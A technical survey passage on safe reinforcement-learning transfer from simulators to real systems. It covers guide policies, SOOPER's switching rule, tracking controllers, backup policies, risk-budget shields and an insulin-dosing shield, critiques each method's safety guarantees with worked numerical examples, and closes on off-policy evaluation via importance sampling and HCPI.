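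In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, each unsafe step uses 1 unit of a budget of 5, 8 or 25, so the guide takes over with most of the budget left. Whether it can stay within the budget depends on the state in which it takes over. Yang and colleagues train the guide to meet its budget from states recorded during its own training, but a student with a different goal may enter states that did not occur in that training.

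### Pulling the student towards the guide

While the student is unsafe, it also earns a bonus for acting like the guide. At each step its reward is

$$r(s,a)+\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid\sigma(s))}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)},$$

plus an entropy bonus. The mapping $\sigma$ removes the readings that the guide didn't have in the source. The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the safety constraint, so it grows only while the student is over its budget.

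Suppose the guide takes the detour with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.2. The student then gains $1.56\lambda$ when it takes the detour and loses $2.77\lambda$ when it takes the edge, an average loss of $1.91\lambda$ per choice. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is high, the student earns the most reward by imitating the guide, but once $\lambda$ is near zero, its reward depends almost entirely on the task.

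The student learns from the guide's steps as well as its own, which can make its estimates unstable because the two policies act so differently. To limit this, the algorithm draws only a quarter of its training samples from the guide's steps. It also weights each of these samples by the student's probability of taking the action divided by the guide's, and keeps the weights between 0.1 and 2.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. A robot had to reach a goal, first with one fixed hazard, then with four hazards and four obstacles, and finally with eight hazards and an obstacle that moved before every run. They also removed parts of the method one at a time in the simplest task.

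| Policy that acts in the target | Safe early in training | Student at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Student, then guide after the first cost | Yes | Safe, high reward |
| Student only | No | Safe, similar reward |
| Guide only | Yes | No safe policy with high reward |

The student evidently has to act for itself to learn the task. A schedule that started with the guide and gradually let the student take more of the steps was unsafe in the two harder tasks. Starting the student from a pre-trained safe policy didn't keep it safe, and sometimes gave worse results than learning from scratch. One rival method was as safe during training, but its expert had already learned the target task, and its student never became safe on its own.

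In all these tests, the source and target had the same safety dynamics. Yang and colleagues warn that the guide may provide no useful safety information if the cost function or the distribution of runs changes.

### Measuring what a guide is worth

Researchers test how much a guide helps by comparing its student with an agent that learns from scratch in the same target environment. Yang and colleagues use four measures for this comparison.

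| Measure | Difference between the two students in |
|---|---|
| Safety jump-start | Cost at the start of training |
| Time to safety | Training time until the cost stays within the budget |
| Return jump-start | Reward at the start of training |
| Time to optimum | Training time until the reward reaches its best level |

Zubia and colleagues turned these descriptions into formulas. If $\tau$ is a first run with the guide and $\tau'$ a first run from scratch, the safety jump-start is

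$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c(\tau)-c(\tau')}{c(\tau')}\right],\qquad c(\tau)=\max\Big(d,\;\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

A negative value means that the guide reduced the cost. Because $c(\tau)$ is never below the budget, a guided cost of 3 counts as 5 when the budget is 5. If the student trained from scratch has a cost of 100, the jump-start is $(5-100)/100=-95\%$. Zubia and colleagues describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, but the printed formula can't produce that value, and a fully safe student scores close to it only if the student trained from scratch is far over the budget. They may have meant to count only the cost above the budget, which would make −100% possible but leave the score undefined whenever the student trained from scratch is safe.

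Averaging a ratio also makes guides look worse than they are. Suppose the first run has a cost of 10 or 30 with equal probability, with or without the guide, and the budget is below 10. The guide has no effect, but the average change in cost across the four combinations is +33%, because tripling the cost counts as +200% and cutting it to a third counts as −67%.

### Guides for different dynamics

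Zubia and colleagues kept this scheme but changed the robot's mass and friction in the target. To prepare the guide, they disturbed its training in the source with random action noise, adversarial action noise or an entropy bonus. They used three source tasks, all with walls that the robot must not hit:

- Task 1 has one hazard in the centre and a budget of 5.
- Task 2 has five hazards that move before every epoch of 2,000 steps, and a budget of 8.
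- Task 3 has eight hazards and eight movable obstacles, which also change places, and a budget of 25.

Under the source dynamics, most guides were safe and earned similar returns, slightly below 20, but entropy weights of 0.1 or more prevented the guide from learning a proper policy. Differences appeared only when Zubia and colleagues ran the guides on their 8-by-8 grid of mass and friction values. The table shows each guide's cost in the worst of the 64 combinations. Random and adversarial noise share the same undisturbed guide.

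| Noise level | Task 1, random | Task 1, adversarial | Task 2, random | Task 2, adversarial | Task 3, random | Task 3, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 862.6 | 536.9 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 880.4 | 353.3 | 769.5 | 635.0 | 219.7 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 840.0 | 842.8 | 626.6 | 89.7 | 338.1 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 484.0 | 692.8 | 713.9 | 725.0 | 166.4 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 790.7 | 91.3 | 773.0 | 286.2 | 459.9 |
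| 0.29 | 3.2 | 38.5 | 95.7 | 233.8 | 859.0 | 699.5 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 742.5 | 271.6 | 211.4 | 833.6 | 255.3 |

In task 1, random noise of 0.23 cut the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 2.3, well within the budget. Noise of 0.29 also met the budget, but 0.35 did not. In task 3, noise of 0.29 raised the worst-case cost from 536.9 to 859.0. No guide in the table met the budget of task 2 or task 3, even on average over the 64 combinations. Entropy bonuses did no better, with worst-case costs of at least 147 in task 1 and over 550 in tasks 2 and 3.

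Zubia and colleagues warn that a single batch of guides can't show which noise level is best. Their tables allow a rough check on how much chance matters. The entropy results include a guide with a weight printed as 0.0, so its training was close to undisturbed. Its worst-case cost in task 1 was 147.4, compared with 805.1 for the undisturbed guide in the table above. If two nearly identical training methods can differ by a factor of five, most of the variation within a column may be due to chance. The drop to 2.3 is much larger and occurs at two neighbouring noise levels, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

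The experiment can't rank the noise levels, but it shows that some guides are much more robust than others. A designer could therefore train several guides, run each in simulators with altered physics and keep the best. This requires no data from the target, but the designer must guess which parameters will change, as with domain randomisation.

### When a robust guide is a poor rescuer

A guide that is safe on its own may still fail to protect a student. Zubia and colleagues give the example of a policy that does nothing, which is safe in many environments but worthless for training. It can also be dangerous when it takes over from a student that has driven into a hazard. It will stay there and incur a cost at every step, while a less conservative guide would drive out.

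Zubia and colleagues measured the safety jump-start of every guide with two kinds of student. One samples its actions from a learned distribution, and the other always picks the same action in the same state. The second kind tends to repeat the mistake that got it stuck, so they added heavy random noise to its actions. The table gives the range over all 42 pairs of guide and task.

| Student | Average over the 64 combinations | Worst combination |
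|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | −64% to +16% | +19% to +264% |
| Fixed choice plus noise | −92% to −72% | −71% to +17% |

The guides usually helped. For students that choose at random, the average change in cost was negative in 39 of the 42 pairs. But in the worst combination, all 42 guided students had a higher first-epoch cost than an unguided student. The average over the worst tenth of combinations was also positive every time, so single outliers don't explain the result. Averaging ratios may have exaggerated it.

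The percentage reductions for the two kinds of student aren't comparable, because each is measured against a different baseline: an unguided student of the same kind, trained from scratch. A large reduction may mean only that the unguided student was very unsafe.

A guide's own robustness poorly predicted how well it protected the student. In task 1, the guide with random noise of 0.29 had a worst-case cost of 3.2 alone, but its worst safety jump-start with a randomly acting student was +195%. The almost undisturbed guide from the entropy tests had a worst-case cost of 147.4 alone, but its worst jump-start was only +45%. Guides should therefore be tested in altered simulators both alone and when taking over from students that have already made a mistake.

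### The hardest transfer

Zubia and colleagues did a full training run in the target on task 2, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, the combination that looked most difficult for the average guide. A heavy robot on a smooth floor takes a long time to slow down or turn. They compared a guide trained with random noise of 0.29, a guide trained by Yang and colleagues' original method, and a student that learned from scratch.

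With the robust guide, the safety jump-start was close to −100%, and Zubia and colleagues conclude that the student was safe from the start. The student also began with a much higher reward than the ordinary guide's student. This is encouraging because the same robust guide had a cost of 95.7 in its worst combination on the grid, against a budget of 8.

However, a jump-start close to −100% doesn't prove that the cost was within the budget. If a student trained from scratch has a cost of 800, a guided cost equal to the budget of 8 gives −99%, and a guided cost of 16, twice the budget, still gives −98%. The comparison also covers only one robust guide in one task under one set of dynamics, so it shows that a nearly safe transfer is possible under difficult conditions, but not how often the method achieves one.

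### Switching before the cost occurs

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that tries to predict safety costs before the first one occurs. It starts with a conservative policy, the prior $\hat\pi$, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. As the robot acts in the target, SOOPER trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state. Disagreement among the networks indicates the model's uncertainty about taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $u_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes.

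Before each action, the algorithm estimates what would happen if the robot took that action and then followed the prior for the rest of the run. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost:

$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+w\,u_n(s_t,a_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

This resembles SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among simulators, except that real data can now reduce the disagreement. The learner's action goes ahead only if

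$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The first term is the cost of the run so far. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior acts instead. The algorithm repeats the check at every step, so the learner can regain control later in the run.

In the corridor, let the detour be the prior, with a known slip probability of 0.02 per step. The robot has no experience of the edge, so it allows for a slip probability of 0.5 there. At the first step, taking one step on the edge and then nine on the detour has a pessimistic cost of $0.5+9\times0.02=0.68$. This is over the budget of 0.6, so the robot takes the detour. At the sixth step, only four more steps remain, so the cost is $0.5+4\times0.02=0.58$, and the robot may try the edge if it hasn't slipped yet. The data it collects there lower its estimate of the edge's slip probability. Once the estimate is down to 0.4, the robot may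 take the edge at the first step.

### Learning in the model

Between real episodes, the learner trains inside the learned model, where unsafe acts harm nobody. A simulated run ends when the switching rule would hand control to the prior, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The learner therefore avoids triggering a handover unless the prior would do better than its own safe options. Since the switching rule is meant to ensure safety, this training needs no cost constraint and can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

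The learner also receives a bonus proportional to $u_n(s,a)$, which encourages it to explore where the model is uncertain. This exploration matters for safety as well as reward, because the rule interrupts even a good, safe policy for as long as the model can't rule out a high cost. More data from the uncertain region can resolve this uncertainty. SOOPER explores while it learns the task, whereas earlier methods first explored without regard to the task and only then looked for a good policy, so they could perform badly for a long time.

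### What the guarantee assumes

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. A second theorem limits the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy. After $N$ episodes the loss is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics and itself grows with $N$. If $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

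The theorems assume Gaussian noise and smooth dynamics, with known limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change. The true dynamics must also stay within the model's stated uncertainty. The prior must meet the budget for all dynamics considered possible at the start, and from every state its future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. The prior therefore has to limit further cost from any state where it may take over from the learner, and a policy that stands still inside a hazard would fail to do this.

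The penalty weight in the theorem is

$$w=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ a factor that widens the model's error bars, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ the standard deviation of the noise in the environment, and $\bar C$ at least the highest cost of a step. With $m=4$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar C=\beta=1$ and noise of 0.1, the weight is 2,970. An uncertainty of just 0.001 at every step would then add about 300 to the cost of a run that can cost at most 100. The learner would never get to act until the model was far more accurate. A practical version therefore needs a much smaller weight, which the theorem doesn't justify.

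The switching rule itself has a weakness when costs depend on chance. Suppose the corridor robot has learned the exact slip probabilities. Until it slips, the rule lets it take the edge at every step, because one more step there never brings the sum near 0.6. After a slip, the sum is above 1 and the robot takes the detour. It behaves the same way under control-switch, with the same expected cost of 0.62. The rule checks each new risk against the whole budget and doesn't count earlier risks that didn't lead to a slip. Those risks still add to the expected cost, because in other runs the robot does slip.

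A stricter rule would count the risks the robot takes against its budget, whether or not it slips. Each step on the edge adds 0.06 to the expected cost compared with the detour, and the detour leaves 0.4 of the budget unused. The robot could then spend six steps on the edge in every run, with an expected cost of 0.56. The problem doesn't arise if outcomes are predictable. The excess should also be small if each cost is small compared with the budget, but in the corridor one slip costs more than the whole budget.

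### Tests of SOOPER

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior was trained on. They compared it with CRPO, with a Lagrangian learner, and with SAILR, the method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, which also uses a backup policy. All the methods started from the same prior, with five training runs per task.

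The safety measure was the highest cost each method reached during training. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each task it improved on the prior at least as much as any other method that stayed safe. In most tests, each cost was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have gone over the budget.

SOOPER also worked in a test where a cart had to swing up a pole and the policy received only three small greyscale images at a time. In another test, where the prior came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator, SOOPER again met its constraint while it learned and outperformed the other methods.

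The best evidence that such learning can work outside a simulator is the hardware experiment, where SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its simulator-trained prior policy without breaking the constraint. A remote-controlled race car, receiving 60 commands a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The researchers repeated the training five times. The car's motors and the tracking cameras had delays, which the theory doesn't cover.

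The experiment used only one car on one task, with a prior that was safe from the start, so it doesn't show what happens if the simulator produces a prior that is unsafe on the real machine, as domain randomisation did on a similar car. Each run also began with a reset to a new starting position. The researchers list learning from one long run without resets as an open problem, along with constraints on the probability of entering particular states.

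If only a few real runs are available, a designer can train a collection of policies in the simulator and use the target only to choose among them. Tangri and Calliess cite Kaushik and colleagues (2022), who chose policies with safe Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses the results so far to decide which policies are safe enough to try. Choosing from a fixed collection takes less data than training a new policy, but it limits the robot to what the stored policies can already do.

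## Controllers and shields that correct the policy during deployment

A policy trained in a simulator can be used unchanged in the target environment if a second component corrects its actions as the policy runs. This component may steer the machine back to where the simulator predicted it would be, or replace an action that looks dangerous with a safer one. Either way, the designer has to know something about the target environment, such as how far its dynamics can push the machine off course in one step.

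### Tracking a plan made in the simulator

Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *ADAPT*, used the trained policy only as a planner. Before a run, the policy acts in the simulator from the real starting state, which produces a plan of states $\bar s_t$ and actions $\bar a_t$. A model predictive controller then tracks this plan on the real machine. At every step it uses an approximate model of the simulator to find the next $N$ actions that minimise

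$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N} (s_k-\bar s_k)^\top Q\,(s_k-\bar s_k) + (a_k-\bar a_k)^\top R\,(a_k-\bar a_k),$$

where $Q$ and $R$ set how much a deviation in state or action counts. The controller carries out the first of these actions, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

The guarantee assumes that the simulator is deterministic and smooth, with next state $f(s,a)$, and that the target differs by a bounded disturbance:

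$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t,\qquad w_t\in W.$$

The controller's approximate model must also be within a bounded distance of $f$. The real state then stays inside a "tube" around the plan for the whole run. The tube is the set of states from which the controller can return to the plan at no more than a fixed cost.

In an invented example, a cart drifts up to 2 cm from its plan at every step, and the controller removes half of the existing error each time. The error then never exceeds $2+1+0.5+\dots=4$ cm. Without the controller, it could reach 2 metres after 100 steps. But if the motor has only enough spare power to correct 1 cm per step, the error can grow without limit. Harrison and colleagues therefore restrict the policy's range of actions during training if it would otherwise use the motors near their limits.

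A tube keeps the cart safe only if the plan stays at least the tube's width away from every obstacle. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't give an explicit tube, so it can't be used directly to guarantee obstacle avoidance. The smoothness assumption also excludes contact, such as a foot hitting the floor.

ADAPT was tested on a simulated car and a simulated two-link arm. When hills, control errors, random noise or a wrong steering parameter were added, the car's task cost was 1.5 to 5 times lower with the controller than without it. On the arm, the controller made little difference when the links were heavier than in training, because it used extra torque to keep to the plan. The tests measured task performance and didn't count safety violations.

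When a car policy was trained on randomised parameters, the controller no longer helped against errors in those parameters, but it still helped a lot against hills and control errors. Harrison and colleagues recommend combining the controller with randomised training.

### Leaving the fast dynamics to a low-level controller

A drone flies sideways by tilting. A policy can choose the tilt angle and let a conventional controller turn the drone to it. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) proved a safety guarantee for this arrangement in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*. They call position and velocity the outer state, and tilt and rotation speed the inner state. The inner state affects the outer one, but not the other way round.

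The policy trains in a simplified model where the drone takes on every commanded tilt instantly. It observes only the outer state. This isn't a cost-preserving abstraction, since the real tilt affects where the drone goes next, so the theorem has to account for the difference between the real and the commanded tilt. If the expected number of unsafe steps in the simplified model is at most $\delta$, the probability of staying in the safe set throughout a run of the full system is at least

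$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The other symbols describe the controller and the commands it receives:

- $e_0$ is the average tracking error at the start, meaning the distance between the real inner state and the commanded one.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the tracking error that remains after one step.
- $\beta$ is the error added per unit of change in the command.
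- $D$ is a limit on the total expected change in the commands over the whole run.
- $L$ is a limit on how much an error in the inner state can change the outer dynamics. If two inner states are a distance $x$ apart, the resulting distributions over the next outer state are at most $Lx$ apart in total variation.

The proof sums the mismatch between the simplified and full dynamics over the run, using the fact that the mismatch at each step is at most $L$ times the tracking error. The initial error shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ each step, so it adds at most $e_0(1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots)=e_0/(1-\alpha)$ to the total tracking error. Each change in the command adds an error that shrinks in the same way. The total mismatch limits how far apart the two distributions over whole runs can be, and therefore how much the probability of staying safe can fall.

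One step of the paper's proof incorrectly bounds the largest mismatch over all commands by the average tracking error. The theorem still holds because the proof only requires a bound on the average mismatch along the run.

### When the cascade bound is vacuous

A hypothetical drone has $\delta=0.02$, $e_0=2°$, $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$ and $L=0.001$ per degree. It tilts 10° forward to accelerate, swings to 10° backward to brake, then levels out. The commands change by $10+20+10=40$ degrees in total, so $D=40°$.

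| Drone | Loss from imperfect tracking | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.084 | 89.6% |
| Slower controller, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.42 | 56% |
| Ten times as many manoeuvres, $D=400°$ | 0.804 | 17.6% |
| Both changes | 4.02 | None |

Once the loss reaches $1-\delta$, the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. This eventually happens to any policy that keeps changing its commands, because $D$ grows with the length of the run. Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a smaller $\delta$ to make up for the loss, but $\delta$ cannot go below zero, and in the first row even $\delta=0$ would guarantee no more than 91.6%.

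The value of $L$ in this example is also very optimistic. For a drone near hover that makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, a tilt error of 1° changes the horizontal speed by about 0.0086 m/s per step. If random gusts change the speed by a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s per step, $L$ is about 0.034, and the loss in the first row rises to 2.9. To get $L=0.001$, the gusts would need a standard deviation of about 3.4 m/s per step. Although calmer air makes flying easier, it makes the bound worse because the two distributions overlap less.

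Without noise, no finite $L$ exists, because even a tiny tilt error is certain to produce a different next state. This is a problem for the paper's own test, because the paper's equations for the simulated quadrotor contain no noise. Rabiei and colleagues also didn't calculate the bound for that test.

In the test, the quadrotor had to fly to a goal on the very edge of its safe region. Rabiei and colleagues varied how fast the tilt controller reacted and how strongly it damped oscillations, and ran 100 flights for each setting. The drone left the safe region only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of at most 5 rad/s) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of at most 0.6). For each of the other settings, 100 flights without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Tracking error was also highest when the controller was slow and poorly damped,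 which supports the claim that better tracking preserves safety.

The training limited the discounted average of the safety cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem requires the expected total number of unsafe steps to be at most 0.025. In a flight of 200 steps, the training limit allows at least five unsafe steps.

To use the theorem, a designer has to know $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the real controller. The simplified model must also give the correct outer dynamics for every inner state. It can omit how the drone turns, but it must represent the drone's mass and the wind correctly.

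### Switching to a backup policy

A controller that follows a policy's commands will also follow dangerous ones. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives an indoor robot with a camera a performance policy, which learns the task, and a backup policy, which learns only to avoid obstacles. A network called the safety critic estimates how dangerous the current situation is. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers the robot away. This can happen before a collision, whereas a guide that waits for the first safety cost would take over only after the robot had hit something.

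The backup policy and the critic learn from a safety Bellman equation, which considers the worst moment of a run instead of adding up costs. In its simplest form, it is

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $g(s)$ is positive if the robot is touching an obstacle and negative if it is clear of one. A negative $V(s)$ means that the robot can still avoid every collision.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* includes a middle training stage, called Lab, that is more realistic than the first simulator and where collisions matter more. The backup policy protects the robot while it explores there. Before the robot moves to real buildings, the PAC-Bayes framework provides a lower bound on its expected performance and safety in unseen environments. Hsu and colleagues report bounds of 70% to 90% and also ran the robot in ten real indoor spaces.

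PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one. Let $N$ be the number of sampled environments and $K$ the KL divergence between the final distribution over policies and one chosen beforehand. A standard form of the bound says that, with 99% confidence,

$$\text{safe rate in new environments}\;\ge\;\text{observed safe rate}-\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(200\sqrt N)}{2N}}.$$

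With $N=1{,}000$ and $K=10$, the square root is about 0.097, so an observed safe rate of 90% guarantees about 80%.

The guarantee is an average over environments as well as over policies. A safe rate of 80% may mean that the robot crashes in a fifth of its runs in every building, or that it always crashes in a fifth of the buildings. The owner of a particular building can't tell which applies. The bound also assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a building with glass walls isn't covered if the sample had none.

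### Finding out how much protection a robot needs

Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, used a few trials in the target environment to decide when a protective policy should take over from the task policy. They worked with legged robots, whose main danger is falling. A safety estimator, trained in simulation, predicts how safe the robot would be if it took one more step under the task policy and then switched to the protective one.

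The robot switches to the protective policy when the estimate falls below one threshold and returns to the task policy when it rises above a higher one. With a single threshold, the robot often switched rapidly back and forth and ended up in states that neither policy had been trained on.

In the target environment, the robot starts with the protective policy alone. Yu and colleagues lower the first threshold after each trial, so the task policy acts more often, until the robot has an unsafe trial. They then lower the second threshold in the same way until the next unsafe trial. The search therefore causes at most two unsafe trials. It returns the thresholds that earned the most reward. As printed, the procedure could return thresholds from a trial in which the robot fell, if that trial earned the most reward before the fall.

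The tests used four simulated robots. Three switched to a different physics engine with delayed commands, and the fourth, a quadruped, had weaker motors and had to climb steps. The method earned 1.7 to 4.8 times as much reward as domain randomisation alone. Searching for the thresholds with Bayesian optimisation increased the reward by another 10% to 26%, but the robots failed 7 to 10 times on average.

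All of this assumes that the protective policy handles new dynamics better than the task policy. Yu and colleagues checked this for three of their robots by running each policy alone in the target environment. The figures are the average share of a full-length run that each robot completed safely.

| Robot | Task policy | Protective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 15% | 75% |
| Half-cheetah | 30% | 100% |
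| Walker | 17% | 97% |

The protective policy often just makes the robot stand upright, which depends less on the exact dynamics than running does. The assumption that the policy will still work under different dynamics is less plausible for a drone, which can't hover without active control. Even the hopper's protective policy completed only three-quarters of a run on average, so it can't always rescue the robot.

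### Shields that keep a risk budget

Research on shields for reinforcement learning goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A shield checks the policy's proposed action against a model of the environment and blocks it if the risk is too high. Most shields need the exact transition probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues instead build a shield from an uncertainty set of transition probabilities, so that the probability of a violation stays below a limit for every member of the set.

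The shield keeps track of how much probability of a violation the policy may still use. Suppose the corridor robot may change route at any step, the highest slip probabilities in the set are 0.08 on the edge and 0.02 on the detour, and the robot may slip at least once in no more than 30% of its runs. If it takes the edge for the first step and doesn't slip, its remaining risk budget $y$ must satisfy

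$$0.08\times1+0.92\,y=0.30,$$

which gives $y=0.239$. After a second step on the edge, the budget is 0.173. The eight remaining steps on the detour carry a risk of 0.149, so the robot can still finish within the limit. A third step on the edge would leave a budget of 0.101, but the last seven steps on the detour carry a risk of 0.132. The shield therefore doesn't let the robot take the third step on the edge with certainty.

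Unlike SOOPER's switching rule, this calculation counts each risk the robot takes, even if it doesn't slip. But the shield limits only the probability of a first violation, so the limit no longer restricts the robot's actions after it has slipped. A designer who cares about further slips needs a different safety condition.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for the whole set. They also prove that, under further conditions, an agent using the shield can earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy. The second result matters because a shield could satisfy the first by blocking everything.

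### Insulin advice for patients the policy has never seen

A shield can also use a learned model that adapts to the target. Kwon and colleagues tested this in their study of simulated diabetes patients. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained policies on one patient and tested them on nine others. They mainly measured the share of time that a patient's blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

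On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in this range 83% to 89% of the time. On new patients, that fell to 74% to 78%, below the 80% that the policies were trained to exceed. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, was below 40% on both groups.

The shield takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, combines each with every meal option and predicts the patient's glucose for each combination. It predicts by mixing several learned glucose curves, with weights fitted to the patient's recent data. It makes an action less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates without using the predictions.

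The table shows time in range without and with the shield for two of the stronger algorithms. CPO is constrained policy optimisation. The last column shows the average change over all eight algorithms.

| Patients | CPO | Lagrangian PPO | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 80.8% → 85.5% | 77.5% → 85.6% | +4.5 points |
| Type 2, with pump | 81.5% → 95.1% | 78.8% → 93.0% | +7.8 points |
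| Type 2, no pump | 74.9% → 80.0% | 77.3% → 81.8% | +4.4 points |

The gains of 13 to 14 points that Kwon and colleagues highlight apply only to type 2 patients with a pump. Among patients without a pump, under three of the algorithms, including Lagrangian PPO, the shield kept glucose in range for longer but also made it swing more.

A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose then fell too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat. The fixed rules sometimes beat the predictive shield, though, when the policy was very poor. The predictive shield mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions that are already likely under the policy, so it can do little if those actions are all bad.

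### When the shield's model is wrong

Suppose the corridor shield uses the simulator's slip probabilities, 0.05 on the edge and 0.0125 on the detour. It then allows five steps on the edge and calculates a 27% risk of a slip during the run. If the real probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, the robot slips in 40% of its runs, even though the shield works as designed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same problem in three small simulated environments, including a version of Pacman. A shield that treated estimated probabilities as exact often missed its safety threshold when it had little or moderate data. Their robust shield, which used 95% confidence for the whole model, met the threshold in the tests. But with too little data, the uncertainty set was so large that they couldn't build a shield.

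Every action in every state was sampled up to 20,000 times in a simulator of the same environment in which the policy then ran. Doing this in a real target environment would require deliberately taking the dangerous actions. If the samples come from a simulator with different dynamics, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulator.

The diabetes shield instead leaves a margin for error by requiring a predicted glucose of at least 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the prediction is more than 10 mg/dL too high with probability at most $\alpha$, an action the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 over the prediction period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In their simulations, the prediction error over two hours averaged 2.8.

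The theorem's guarantee is weakened because the shield checks several actions at once. Suppose ten candidate actions are all unsafe, and each has an independent 5% chance that its prediction is too high by more than 10. The chance that at least one of them passes the check is 40%. The guarantee also covers only one prediction period. A week has 84 two-hour periods, so if each has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure during the week is 57%.

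The working shield also departs from the theorem in two ways. It lowers the probability of a dangerous action without ruling it out, and it switches off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors there led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. In that range the patient depends on the original policy, even though glucose below 70 is already too low.

Recent data don't capture everything that will affect glucose over the next two hours. Kwon and colleagues note that unannounced meals and acute stress may invalidate the predictions. If a patient eats without telling the system, a confident forecast could be wrong by far more than 10 mg/dL, and the shield would have no warning.

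## Testing a policy on target data before it is deployed

A shield checks each action while a policy runs. If a safe policy is already running in the target environment, an operator can instead test a new policy before deploying it there. The test uses only data recorded from the running policy, called the baseline, to evaluate the proposed replacement, called the candidate.

### Reweighting the baseline's runs

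Suppose the corridor has $p=0.08$ and the robot picks a route at random at the start of each run. The baseline takes the edge with probability 0.4, and the candidate would take it with probability 0.6. Edge runs are too rare in the baseline's records to represent the candidate, so the operator gives each of them a weight of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Each detour run gets a weight of $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$. Edge runs cost 0.8 on average and detour runs 0.2, so the weighted average is

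$$0.4\times1.5\times0.8+0.6\times0.67\times0.2\approx0.56.$$

The candidate has never run, but its estimated cost is within the budget of 0.6. For a candidate that always takes the edge, the weights are 2.5 and 0. Its estimated cost is 0.8, which exceeds the budget, so the operator rejects it.

This technique is called importance sampling. When the policy makes a choice at every step, the weight at step $t$ is the product of the ratios so far:

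$$\rho_t=\prod_{i\le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{cand}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad C_{P^*}(\pi_{\text{cand}})=\mathbb{E}_{P^*,\pi_{\text{base}}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\rho_t\,c_t\Big].$$

The dynamics $P^*$ are unknown but the same for both policies, so the transition probabilities cancel and the weights contain only action probabilities. The operator therefore needs no model of the target. However, the baseline must have some chance of taking any action that the candidate might take. If it always takes the detour, there are no edge runs to reweight.

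Long runs make the estimate unreliable because the ratios multiply. Suppose the robot picks its route again at each step, with the same probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. After ten steps, the weight of a run lies between 0.017 and 58. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight rises from 1.17 after one step to 4.7 after ten and about 5 million after 100. By then almost every run has a weight close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few rare runs with enormous weights.

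### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate of 0.56 could also be due to chance, so the operator needs a bound on the sampling error. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI; Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$, then returns a policy that performs worse than the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It uses part of the records to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a confidence bound on that policy's performance. To check a safety budget in the same way, the operator needs an upper confidence bound on cost.

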